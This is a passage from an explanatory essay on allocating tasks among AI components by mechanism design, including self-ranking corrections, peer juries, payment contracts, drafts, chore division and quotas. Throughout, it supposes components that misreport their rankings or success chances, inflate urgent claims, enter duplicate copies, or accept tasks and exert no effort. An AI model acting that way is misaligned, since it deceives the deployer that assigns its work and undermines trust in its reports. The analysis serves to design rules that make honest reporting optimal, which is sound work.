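A deployer's own tests are noisy too, especially if it can do only a few trial runs. A component's ranking of its tasks can reduce that noise. *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (Su, 2021) uses this idea in the isotonic mechanism, a method for conferences where reviewers' scores are unreliable and authors submit several papers at once. Each author ranks her own papers, and the conference adjusts the scores as little as needed to fit her ranking.

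Suppose the deployer has X try each task four times, and X reports the ranking A, B, C. With yₐ, y_b and y_c as the measured success rates, the corrected rates rₐ, r_b and r_c are the numbers that minimise

(yₐ − rₐ)² + (y_b − r_b)² + (y_c − r_c)², subject to rₐ ≥ r_b ≥ r_c.

In practice, the deployer averages neighbouring rates that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until none are.

| | A | B | C |
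|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Measured in four runs | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Corrected | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

C did better than B in the trial runs, which contradicts the ranking, so each gets the average of their two results. The sum of squared errors falls from 650 to 87.5. Su proves that using an honest and correct ranking never increases this error on average. The benefit grows with the number of tasks. If the noise and the spread between the best and worst task stay the same, having eight times as many tasks multiplies the total error of the raw results by eight but only about doubles the worst-case error after correction.

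If X misjudges itself, the correction makes the rates less accurate. If X had sincerely reported the ranking C, B, A, all three corrected rates would have been 50 and the error would have risen to 1,400. A deployer who doubts the ranking can average the corrected and raw rates. Su shows that the average is still more accurate than the raw rates if the ranking is right, but leaves open whether the component would still report honestly.

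### Why honesty depends on the payoff

Su's guarantee of honesty has three conditions. The component must know the true order. The noise must follow the same pattern for every task. Trial runs meet this condition only roughly, because results vary less for a task whose chance of success is near 0 or 100 percent than for one near 50. The component's total utility must also be a sum of convex functions of its corrected scores, so each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before.

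Convexity matters because averaging never changes the total of the scores. It only pulls them together. If the trial runs happened to measure X's chances exactly, an honest ranking would leave them at 80, 40 and 30, while the reverse ranking would turn them all into 50. Whether X gains from that depends on how the deployer uses the scores:

| X's ranking | Corrected scores | Tasks won on average against two unknown rivals | Tasks won with a cutoff of 50 |
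|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | 80, 40, 30 | 0.89 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 50, 50, 50 | 0.75 | 3 |

In the third column, each task goes to the component with the highest score, and X has two rivals whose scores are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A score of r beats both with probability (r/100)². This probability is convex in r, so X prefers one high score to three middling ones and ranks honestly. In the last column, X gets every task on which it scores at least 50. This step function is not convex, and X can use its high score on A to lift B and C over the cutoff. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) describes the same problem for an author who only wants papers accepted. With papers of quality 2, −1 and −1 and a cutoff of 0, she gets all three accepted by ranking the best one last.

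A deployer who uses this method should therefore avoid fixed cutoffs, except when only one item can win. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) shows that honest ranking is then optimal under the mechanism even without convex utility. An honest ranking makes the top score as high as possible, here 80 instead of 50, so it gives the best chance of passing any cutoff. The same reasoning would apply to a deployer who considers each component only for its highest-scoring task, as long as the component's utility depends on whether it gets a task and not on which one.

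The component doesn't need to know the exact order. Su proves that it will also sort its tasks honestly into groups of fixed sizes, such as a best five and a next five. The extended version of Su's paper, *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2022), proves that with convex utility, only questions made up of pairwise comparisons can secure honest answers.

### Producers who rank their own models

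*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar correction for the public leaderboards that rank AI models by users' votes. Each producer ranks its own models, and the site then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its producer ranked above it. The main purpose is to stop producers from gaining an advantage by entering several copies of a model.

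This rule would change X's trial-run scores from 75, 25 and 50 to 75, 25 and 25, whereas Su's would give 75, 37.5 and 37.5. If the producer's ranking is correct, the largest error in any score can't increase, and here it falls from 20 points to 15.

Producers don't always have a reason to rank correctly. In an example from Hays and colleagues, a producer has a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. Neither can win the overall leaderboard, but the open model might win the one for open-weight models. If the producer ranks the closed model first and that model happens to get a low score, the rule lowers the open model's score as well. The producer can avoid this by ranking the open model first, even though it is weaker.

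A component that strongly prefers task B but is only slightly better at A could do the same thing. The rule never lowers the score of the task a component ranks first, so its competence ranking may partly reflect its preferences. Hays and colleagues prove that the gain from a false ranking shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate. They also describe a variant that applies the producer's ranking only to models whose scores are too close for the votes to separate. A deployer could similarly ignore a component's ranking wherever the deployer's own tests give a clear answer.

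### Components that rank one another

Components that have worked together may have information about which of them is best at a task, but each may understate its rivals' competence to improve its own chance of being chosen. Niemeyer and Preusser (2025), in *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information*, study how to use such information when every agent wants the same single item and there are no payments. They show that agents have no incentive to lie exactly when an agent's report has no effect on its own chance of getting the item, though the report can still affect which of the others gets it.

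The simplest rule with this property is a jury. The deployer decides in advance which components will judge and which are candidates, and a judge can never win. If X, Y and Z have chances of 50, 75 and 25 percent on task A and know one another's abilities, the results are:

| Judge | Chosen component | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 75% |
| Y | X | 50% |
| Z | Y | 75% |

With a judge drawn at random, the average is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent if the deployer gives the task to a random component. The deployer does better still if it already suspects that Z is weak at A and makes Z the judge. Niemeyer and Preusser prove that with up to three agents and an item that someone must receive, the best jury does at least as well as any rule under which agents cannot gain by lying.

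In larger groups, a jury wastes good candidates. Niemeyer and Preusser suggest an alternative in which every component is both judge and candidate. With 100 components, the deployer estimates the value of each one using only the reports of the other 99, then draws one at random from the top ten. The chosen component's report about its rivals has influenced its own rank, so the deployer checks whether it would have made the top ten whatever it had reported. If so, it gets the task. Otherwise, no component does. A component's own report therefore has no effect on its chance of getting the task, which is one in ten if it passes the check and zero if it doesn't. The rule works well when no component has information that is crucial for judging a large share of the others, because the deployer then rarely leaves the task unassigned.

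These rules cover one task at a time, and a judge can gain indirectly when there are several. If Z judges who gets task A and also hopes to get task B, it can recommend that A go to its strongest rival for B, which takes that rival out of the competition. The deployer could prevent this by fixing Z's own task before asking for its opinion. Z would then have no stake in the result and so no reason to lie, but it might not judge carefully because it would have no reason to do that either. The bias that Betley and colleagues found towards certain model names could also still affect its verdict.

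### Checking claims against results

Deployers can also let components choose how much to depend on a later test. *Optimal assignment mechanisms with imperfect verification* (Pereyra and Silva, 2023) studies a planner who can't use payments but will see a signal related to each agent's private information. In the optimal rule, each agent first chooses a track, which sets the scores it will need.

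As an illustration, suppose a deployer has large and small shares of compute, worth 2 and 1 to every component. On the bold track, a component gets a large share if it scores at least 60 on the test and nothing otherwise. On the safe track, it needs 80 for a large share but gets a small one for any score from 30 to 79. A strong component and a weak one face these odds:

| | 80 or more | 60 to 79 | 30 to 59 | Below 30 | Value of bold track | Value of safe track |
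|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Weak | 10% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The strong component chooses the bold track and the weak one the safe track, so the deployer can tell them apart and give strong components more large shares than it could using the test alone. However, a strong component with an unlucky score gets nothing, even if small shares are left over. Pereyra and Silva find that this waste is necessary. If every agent must receive something, or if all the items are of equal quality, the planner does best to ignore the agents' choices and rely on the signal alone. The method also requires components to predict their own scores, which overconfident models often can't do.

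If the deployer can pay, it can make payment depend on whether the task succeeds. In *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2009) point out that ordinary auctions are designed on the assumption that every winner finishes the job. A data centre that charges £10 and always succeeds may be a better choice than one that charges £5 and succeeds 10 percent of the time.

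A simple scheme works much like a second-price auction. The component that reports the highest chance of success on task A gets the task and receives 1 if it succeeds. It pays the second-highest reported chance whether or not it succeeds. If all three report honestly, Y wins and its expected gain is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. If X reports 90 percent to beat Y, X's expected gain is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25. Honest reporting is the best strategy because a component gains from winning only if its true chance is higher than the others' reports.

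But X would lose just as much if it sincerely believed it had a 90 percent chance, and the deployer would again have assigned the task to the wrong component. Ramchurn and colleagues deal with this by combining a component's own estimate with estimates from others that have seen its work. They prove that honest reports are still optimal when payments depend on success. Finding the best allocation becomes hard as the number of tasks grows, but their program handled 50 agents and 6 tasks within a minute.

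### Paying for effort as well as honesty

A component may also have to spend something to do a task well, for instance compute from its own budget. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, analyse contracts for agents that privately know both their chance of success p and their cost of effort c. The deployer earns 1 if the task succeeds and pays the agent an amount α only in that case. Effort is worthwhile for the agent if

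αp ≥ c, or equivalently α ≥ c/p.

For a single task, Bollini and colleagues show that the agent's incentives depend only on the ratio c/p. This limits what the deployer can achieve. Suppose it doesn't know which of these describes component X:

| X's type | Chance p | Cost c | Smallest payment c/p | Deployer's profit at that payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 |
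| Capable | 75% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 |

The deployer would earn more from the capable type, but under any contract that makes honesty optimal, a type with a lower ratio must be at least as likely to get the task. If the deployer favoured the capable type, the cheap type would claim to be capable and collect the higher payment.

Private information can therefore greatly reduce the deployer's earnings. With N agents and K possible types for each, the best contract earns at least 1/(NK) of what the deployer could earn if it knew every type, and in the worst cases little more than that. For three components with four types each, the guarantee is a twelfth. The deployer can achieve this guarantee with a simple contract that fixes one component and one payment in advance and offers the task only if that component's ratio is low enough.

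With several tasks, there may be no best contract. Bollini and colleagues construct a case with two agents and two tasks in which the deployer can always earn slightly more by making certain assignments rarer and paying more for success in them. For a fixed number of agents, they give a method that comes as close as desired to the highest possible profit.

All these contracts assume that the component values the payment. Suppose X values each unit of payment at only w, and gains 0.1 just from having task A. By claiming 90 percent in the auction-like scheme, it now gains 0.1 − 0.25w, so X benefits from lying if w is below 0.4. If w is zero, X's payoff depends only on its chance of getting the task, as in the inflation game, and its report is worthless again. The smallest payment that makes X try also rises, from c/p to c/(wp). For the low-cost type, that is 0.40 if w is 0.5 but 2 if w is 0.1,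 which is twice what the task is worth to the deployer. If w is zero and effort has any cost, no payment is large enough, and X will accept the task and do nothing. The deployer then has to reward X with something it does value, such as a larger share of compute, or rely on its own tests.

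## Several tasks per component, identical copies and repeated rounds

Serial dictatorship is strategyproof when each component takes one task. A deployer with more tasks than components might let the components keep taking turns until every task is assigned, but then a component may gain by misreporting its ranking.

Suppose components P and Q take turns picking from four tasks, with P first, until each has two. P values tasks a, b, c and d at 10, 9, 1 and 0, and Q ranks them b, c, a, d. A bundle's value is the sum of its tasks' values.

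| P's first pick | Q's pick | P's pick | Q's pick | P's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (honest) | b | c | d | 11 |
| b | c | a | d | 19 |

P can leave its favourite for later because Q would rather have b or c. The lie leaves Q worse off, with c and d instead of b and d.

Harvard Business School has used a draft of this kind to allocate courses since the 1990s, reversing the order after each round. Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon found in 2012 that students misreported their preferences and that this made the allocation worse.

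### Letting each component take its whole quota

The deployer can restore safety by having each component take all its tasks in a single turn. The component then has no later turn to plan for, so it should take its favourites.

However, letting each component in turn choose all its tasks at once can give very uneven results. If P and Q both had P's values, the first to choose would take a and b, worth 19, and leave the other with 1. If they alternated, picking one task at a time and honestly, they would get 11 and 9. Budish and Cantillon found that the Harvard draft, even though students misreported their preferences, served them better than letting each in turn choose a whole schedule would have.

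One way to measure unevenness is the maximin share, or "fair share". A component's fair share is the most value it could guarantee itself if it divided the tasks into as many bundles as there are components and then received the worst bundle. With two components and task values of 10, 9, 1 and 0, the fair share is 10, so the component that chooses second gets a tenth of its fair share.

Unequal quotas can help. If the first component takes one task and the other takes three, each gets exactly 10. But this works less well as the number of tasks grows. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) cites a proof that with two components and m tasks, no strategyproof rule without a lottery can guarantee both components more than 1/⌊m/2⌋ of their fair share, which is 2 percent for 100 tasks.

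Lotteries do better. In the lottery that Ma and colleagues start from, each component nominates its favourite tasks, or just one task if there are two components. With two components, the chance of getting a task is 1/2, plus 1/2 if the component nominated it, minus 1/2 if the other component did. If both nominate honestly, P gets a, Q gets b, and a coin flip decides who gets c and who gets d. P's expected utility is then 10.5. If P nominates b instead, it has an even chance of getting each task, and its expected utility falls to 10. P's nomination only determines which task gets the extra 1/2 chance, and that extra chance is worth most on P's favourite task.

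Such a rule is "truthful in expectation", which means that a lie may turn out well in a particular draw but can't raise a component's average. The table shows how much of its fair share each component can be sure of in every draw when the deployer uses only rankings:

| Components | Best known rule that is truthful in expectation | Upper limit for any rule, even with honest components |
|---|---|---|
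| 3 | 29% | 55% |
| 10 | 21% | 34% |
| 100 | 14% | 19% |

The values in both columns shrink towards zero as the pool grows. Ma and colleagues' own rule also uses the components' reported values and guarantees a sixth, or about 17 percent, for any number of components. The rule that uses only rankings has the better guarantee for pools of up to 31 components.

### Why a ranking of tasks doesn't rank bundles

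Suppose R and S both rank four tasks in the order a, b, c, d. R values them at 10, 9, 8 and 0, and S at 10, 2, 1 and 0. In a draft whose order reverses after the first round, R takes a, S takes b and c, and R gets d. R's bundle is worth 10 to it, and S's is worth 3. Exchanging bundles would raise R's value to 17 and S's to 10.

The deployer couldn't have seen this in the rankings. If values are additive, the deployer can use the rankings to settle most comparisons between pairs of tasks. For example, a and b together must be worth more than a and c. But the deployer can't tell from the rankings whether a and d together are worth more than b and c. Rankings alone are therefore enough to check Pareto efficiency when each component gets one task, but not when components get several.

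The value of a bundle of tasks often isn't the sum of the values of its tasks. Two bugs in the same file may take little longer to fix than one, while two long jobs may not both fit into a component's budget. The deployer could ask components to rank bundles, but 20 tasks form over a million bundles.

*Stable Task Allocation in Multi-Agent Systems with Lexicographic Preferences* (Reveliotis and Robillard, 2025) considers agents that travel between repair jobs. Each agent can take any set of jobs that fits into its working day. The paper avoids the problem by assuming that an agent prefers whichever set contains its favourite job. If both sets or neither contain it, the agent compares them by the next job in its ranking, and so on. A ranking of single jobs then determines the ranking of all sets. The assumption suits S, which cares mostly about a, but is wrong about R. It also doesn't make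 alternating picks safe, because P would still rather have a and b than a and c.

Reveliotis and Robillard also show that some of these problems have no stable allocation, meaning that whichever allocation the deployer chooses, some agents and job owners would prefer a different arrangement among themselves. With one task per component, deferred acceptance always finds a stable allocation.

### Tasks that nobody wants

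Some tasks are chores, which every component would rather avoid but one of them must do. The long sorting jobs that language models tended to avoid in Wang and colleagues' experiments may be an example. A component's fair share of chores is the smallest burden it could guarantee itself if it divided them into bundles and then had to do the worst bundle.

Rankings are more useful for chores than for wanted tasks. *Approximate and Strategyproof Maximin Share Allocation of Chores with Ordinal Preferences* (Aziz, Li and Wu, 2020) gives a rule that uses only rankings and keeps every component's burden to at most 5/3 of its fair share, however many components there are. The factor is 4/3 for two components and 7/5 for three, and no deterministic rule based on rankings can do better in those cases.

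A simpler rule shows why a constant factor is possible. Each of n components gets one chore from the n worst in its own ranking, one from the next n, and so on. Each chore after the first is no more burdensome than the average of the group before it. The component's total burden is therefore at most that of the worst chore plus 1/n of the burden of the rest. No single chore's burden can exceed the fair share, and the burden of all the chores together can't exceed n times the fair share. The component's burden is therefore at most 2 − 1/n times its fair share. Wanted tasks have no similar limit on how much of the total value a single task can hold.

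These factors assume honest rankings. Alternating picks are as open to manipulation with chores as with wanted tasks. Aziz and colleagues therefore also study quotas, with one turn for each component. For wanted tasks, the best quotas of this kind give one task to every component but the last, which gets everything left over. For chores, the components that choose early should take more, because they get the easy ones. With eight chores and three components, their method gives quotas of 4, 2 and 2:

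- The first component takes the four chores that cost it least. The other four each cost at least as much as the average chore it took, and if it divided all eight into three bundles, at least one bundle would contain two of those four. Its fair share is therefore at least half of what it pays.
- Each of the others does two chores, and neither chore can cost more than its fair share.

In large pools, the method can keep each component's burden to at most twice its fair share when there are up to about 3.7 chores per component. The limit rises to three times the fair share for up to about 10 chores per component, and to four times for up to about 30.

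Lotteries improve on this too. *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?*, a 2025 paper, could still describe the understanding of truthful rules for chores as considerably more limited than for wanted items. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation MMS Allocations for Chores*, have since found a rule that works for any number of components and keeps every component within 1.97 times its fair share in every draw. For pools of up to 65, they get a lower factor from rankings alone. With three components and five chores, the procedure is:

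1. Each component names its worst chore. The deployer pairs that component's other four chores by rank, the two harder ones together and the two easier ones together.
2. The deployer draws one component by lottery to do a single chore.
3. The other two components each get one chore from each of their own pairs. The deployer finds two ways to do this that together use each of a component's unnamed chores once, and flips a coin between them.
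4. The component drawn in step 2 does the chore that is left.

Suppose X names chore 1 and has the pairs 2–3 and 4–5, Y names chore 2 and has the pairs 1–3 and 4–5, and the lottery picks Z:

| Coin | X does | Y does | Z does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 | 1 |
| Tails | 3 and 5 | 1 and 4 | 2 |

Over all the draws, naming a chore lowers a component's chance of having to do it by a third and doesn't change its chances of doing the others, so it should name the chore it most wants to avoid. Lin and colleagues prove that no component bears more than 1.5 times its fair share. For two components, a related rule achieves 4/3, and they show that no rule that is truthful in expectation can do better.

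A component can safely report its true ranking here only if it minimises its average disutility. For a risk-averse component, like the models Buchanan and Foster tested, the combination of chores it receives also matters, and its ranking affects it.

### When the deployer knows who does what well

So far the deployer has been trying to satisfy the components. The hospital in Valenzuela-Stookey's example instead minimises a known cost. It doesn't know which cases its doctors prefer, and it must let them keep their old caseloads if they want to. A deployer whose components have no right to keep their old tasks can choose the lowest-cost assignment without asking them anything. But the model could apply if the components belong to different teams, each entitled to keep its current arrangement.

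Suppose X and Y each handle ten tasks of type A and ten of type B, and the deployer knows what it costs to correct their mistakes:

| | Cost per A task | Cost per B task |
|---|---|---|
| X | $1 | $3 |
| Y | $2 | $2 |

The deployer proposes that X take three A tasks from Y and give Y two B tasks, which would save $3 on X's work and $2 on Y's. The deployer asks each separately and makes the trade only if both agree. X should agree if three A tasks burden it less than two B tasks, and Y should agree if they burden it more. A component that agrees on this basis ends up with either its present workload or one it prefers, so honesty is obviously safe.

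Valenzuela-Stookey proves that offering agents a choice can reduce the deployer's cost whenever the agents differ in performance and their preferences are uncertain. The proof assumes that every agent currently does some of each task and that the same range of preferences is possible for all of them. If that range is wide enough, offering a choice is also the only way to improve on the current assignment, because any reassignment the deployer imposed would give some agent more of a task it might particularly dislike.

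The deployer can offer more than one trade but must choose them carefully. Suppose X can either take on A tasks, losing two B tasks for each, or give up A tasks, gaining 1.5 B tasks for each. If an A task is 1.75 times as burdensome to X as a B task, both trades appeal to X. To choose between them, X has to guess how many tasks the deployer would exchange under each. If the two rates were swapped, at most one trade could appeal to X, whatever its preferences.

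According to Valenzuela-Stookey, every obviously strategyproof rule in a broad class of trading rules has essentially this form. Each option is a direction of trade at a fixed rate, starting from the present workload, and no preferences make two directions attractive at once. With three types of task, an agent can have at most three directions, plus the option of keeping its present workload. The agents choose directions and the deployer then decides how much to trade, so the deployer never does worse than before by its own estimates. Finding the best set of options is still a hard computational problem.

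### Limiting how often a component can make a claim

Many deployers allocate similar tasks repeatedly, which gives them a way to learn how strong each component's preferences are. Suppose X and Y both want the same block of compute every day. Each day it is worth either 9 or 1 to each of them, with equal probability, independently of the other component and of earlier days. If the deployer gives the block to whichever component reports "urgent" and breaks ties by lottery, both will report "urgent" every day. The block then goes to one of them at random and is worth 5 on average. If both reported honestly, the average would be 7, because the block would be worth 9 except on the quarter of days when neither component has an urgent need.

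Suppose each component may report "urgent" on only half the days. A false claim today uses up a claim that X may need later, so X does best to save its claims for the days when the block is worth 9. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 2007 that with enough repetitions, quotas like this let a planner get arbitrarily close to an efficient outcome without payments.

The quota sometimes forces a wrong report, but less often as the number of repetitions grows. Over four days, X might have three urgent needs and only two claims. If X has to use its quota exactly, it must misreport on an average of about 19 percent of days in a four-day run, but only 4 percent in a 100-day run.

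The deployer must also know how often a component's needs are urgent. If the block were worth 9 to X on nine days out of ten, a quota of one half would force X to report many urgent needs as not urgent. Jackson and Sonnenschein's result also assumes that needs are independent from one round to the next and that a component adds up its utility over all rounds. A language model that keeps no memory between rounds may use up its claims in the first few days. The deployer can help by including the remaining quota in each request, or by asking the component to rank several days' needs at once if it can foresee them.

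### Replacing a rotation

Rotation is a common way to assign work that arrives over time. Each new task goes to the agent at the front of a queue, who then moves to the back. Courts assign cases to judges this way, and load balancers often use the same method to distribute requests among copies of a model. In the long run, each agent gets about the same number and mix of tasks, but rotation ignores what the agents are good at and what they prefer.

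*Reforming Rotations* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement for rotation when work falls into two types, such as hard and easy. Each agent starts with an equal share of both types and can exchange one for the other. The planner sets each agent's exchange rates to steer it towards work it does well. The trades determine each agent's target for each type, and each new task goes to the agent furthest below its target for that type.

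For example, suppose X's target is 70 percent of the hard tasks and Y's is 30 percent, and that X has done four of the first six and Y two. After a seventh hard task, their targets will be 4.9 and 2.1 tasks. X is 0.9 short of its target and Y is 0.1 short, so X gets the task.

Baron and colleagues simulated the method using Michigan child-protection records from 2008 to 2016 and a survey of how burdensome investigators find different cases. Compared with the existing rotation, the method reduced unnecessary foster placements by 14 percent in their main analysis, and also reduced the number of children left in homes where they later suffered maltreatment. About a quarter of investigators were better off by at least 10 percent, and none were worse off. A simpler scheme that fixed each investigator's total number of cases and ignored preferences achieved better outcomes for children, but left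 27 percent of investigators worse off by at least 10 percent. A deployer that doesn't need its components' consent might well choose the simpler scheme.

These results come from simulations, and the method is only approximately strategyproof, and only with many agents and a long run of tasks. It also needs good estimates of performance. The rotation helped supply these because it assigned cases almost at random, so differences in results reflected the investigators rather than their choice of cases. A deployer that plans to replace a rotation should therefore use it to collect data first.

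### Identical copies

A lottery that treats every component equally can reward an operator for adding copies. Suppose three operators have one component each, and one of them adds two copies of its component. The deployer has three tasks and assigns them by random serial dictatorship.

| | One of three components | Three of five |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing first | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| Chance of at least one of the first two turns | 2/3 | 9/10 |
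| Tasks received on average | 1 | 1.8 |

Strategyproofness does not protect against identical copies, because each copy can rank the tasks honestly. Copies also get around quotas on reports, because three copies can make three times as many urgent claims as one.

The deployer can instead draw lots by operator. Each of the three operators then has a one-third chance of choosing first, however many copies it runs, and sends one component to do the task it chose. If there are more tasks than operators, repeated turns would bring back the problem with P and Q, because each operator is in effect a single chooser that takes several tasks. Giving each operator its whole quota in one turn again avoids this problem.

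Treating operators equally may be wrong if one serves a hundred clients and another serves two. The deployer can instead weight the lottery by something an operator can't increase by splitting itself up, such as the compute it has paid for. If an operator with a weight of 1/3 then enters three copies, each gets 1/9, and the operator's chance of choosing first is unchanged. The deployer must also withdraw the other two copies once one has chosen, or together they would have a one-in-four chance of taking the next turn too.

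All this requires the deployer to know which components have the same operator. An operator can register copies under different names, so the deployer should tie each entry to something hard to duplicate, such as a verified business account.

### Swaps after the allocation

R and S would both gain by exchanging bundles. But if components expect to be able to swap tasks afterwards, they may choose differently in the first place, even under a rule that is otherwise strategyproof.

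Suppose P and Q each take two tasks in a single turn, P first, with these new values:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

If P honestly takes a and b, it gets 14 and Q gets 12, and no swap would help both. If P takes a and c instead, Q is left with b and d, worth 3. P can then offer c for both. Q accepts, because c is worth 10 to it, and P ends up with a, b and d, worth 15. P gains one point over choosing honestly by taking c mainly because Q values it. The deployer can prevent this by allowing only one-for-one swaps. P could still trade c for b, but it would end up with the same 14 it gets by choosing honestly.

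Swaps can also undo the deployer's priorities. In the earlier example, deferred acceptance gave A to Z and B to X, although each prefers the other's task. If they swap, Z does B even though Y wanted B and had higher priority for it. A deployer whose priorities reflect measured performance should therefore forbid such swaps and check which component did each task, especially when one operator runs both components.
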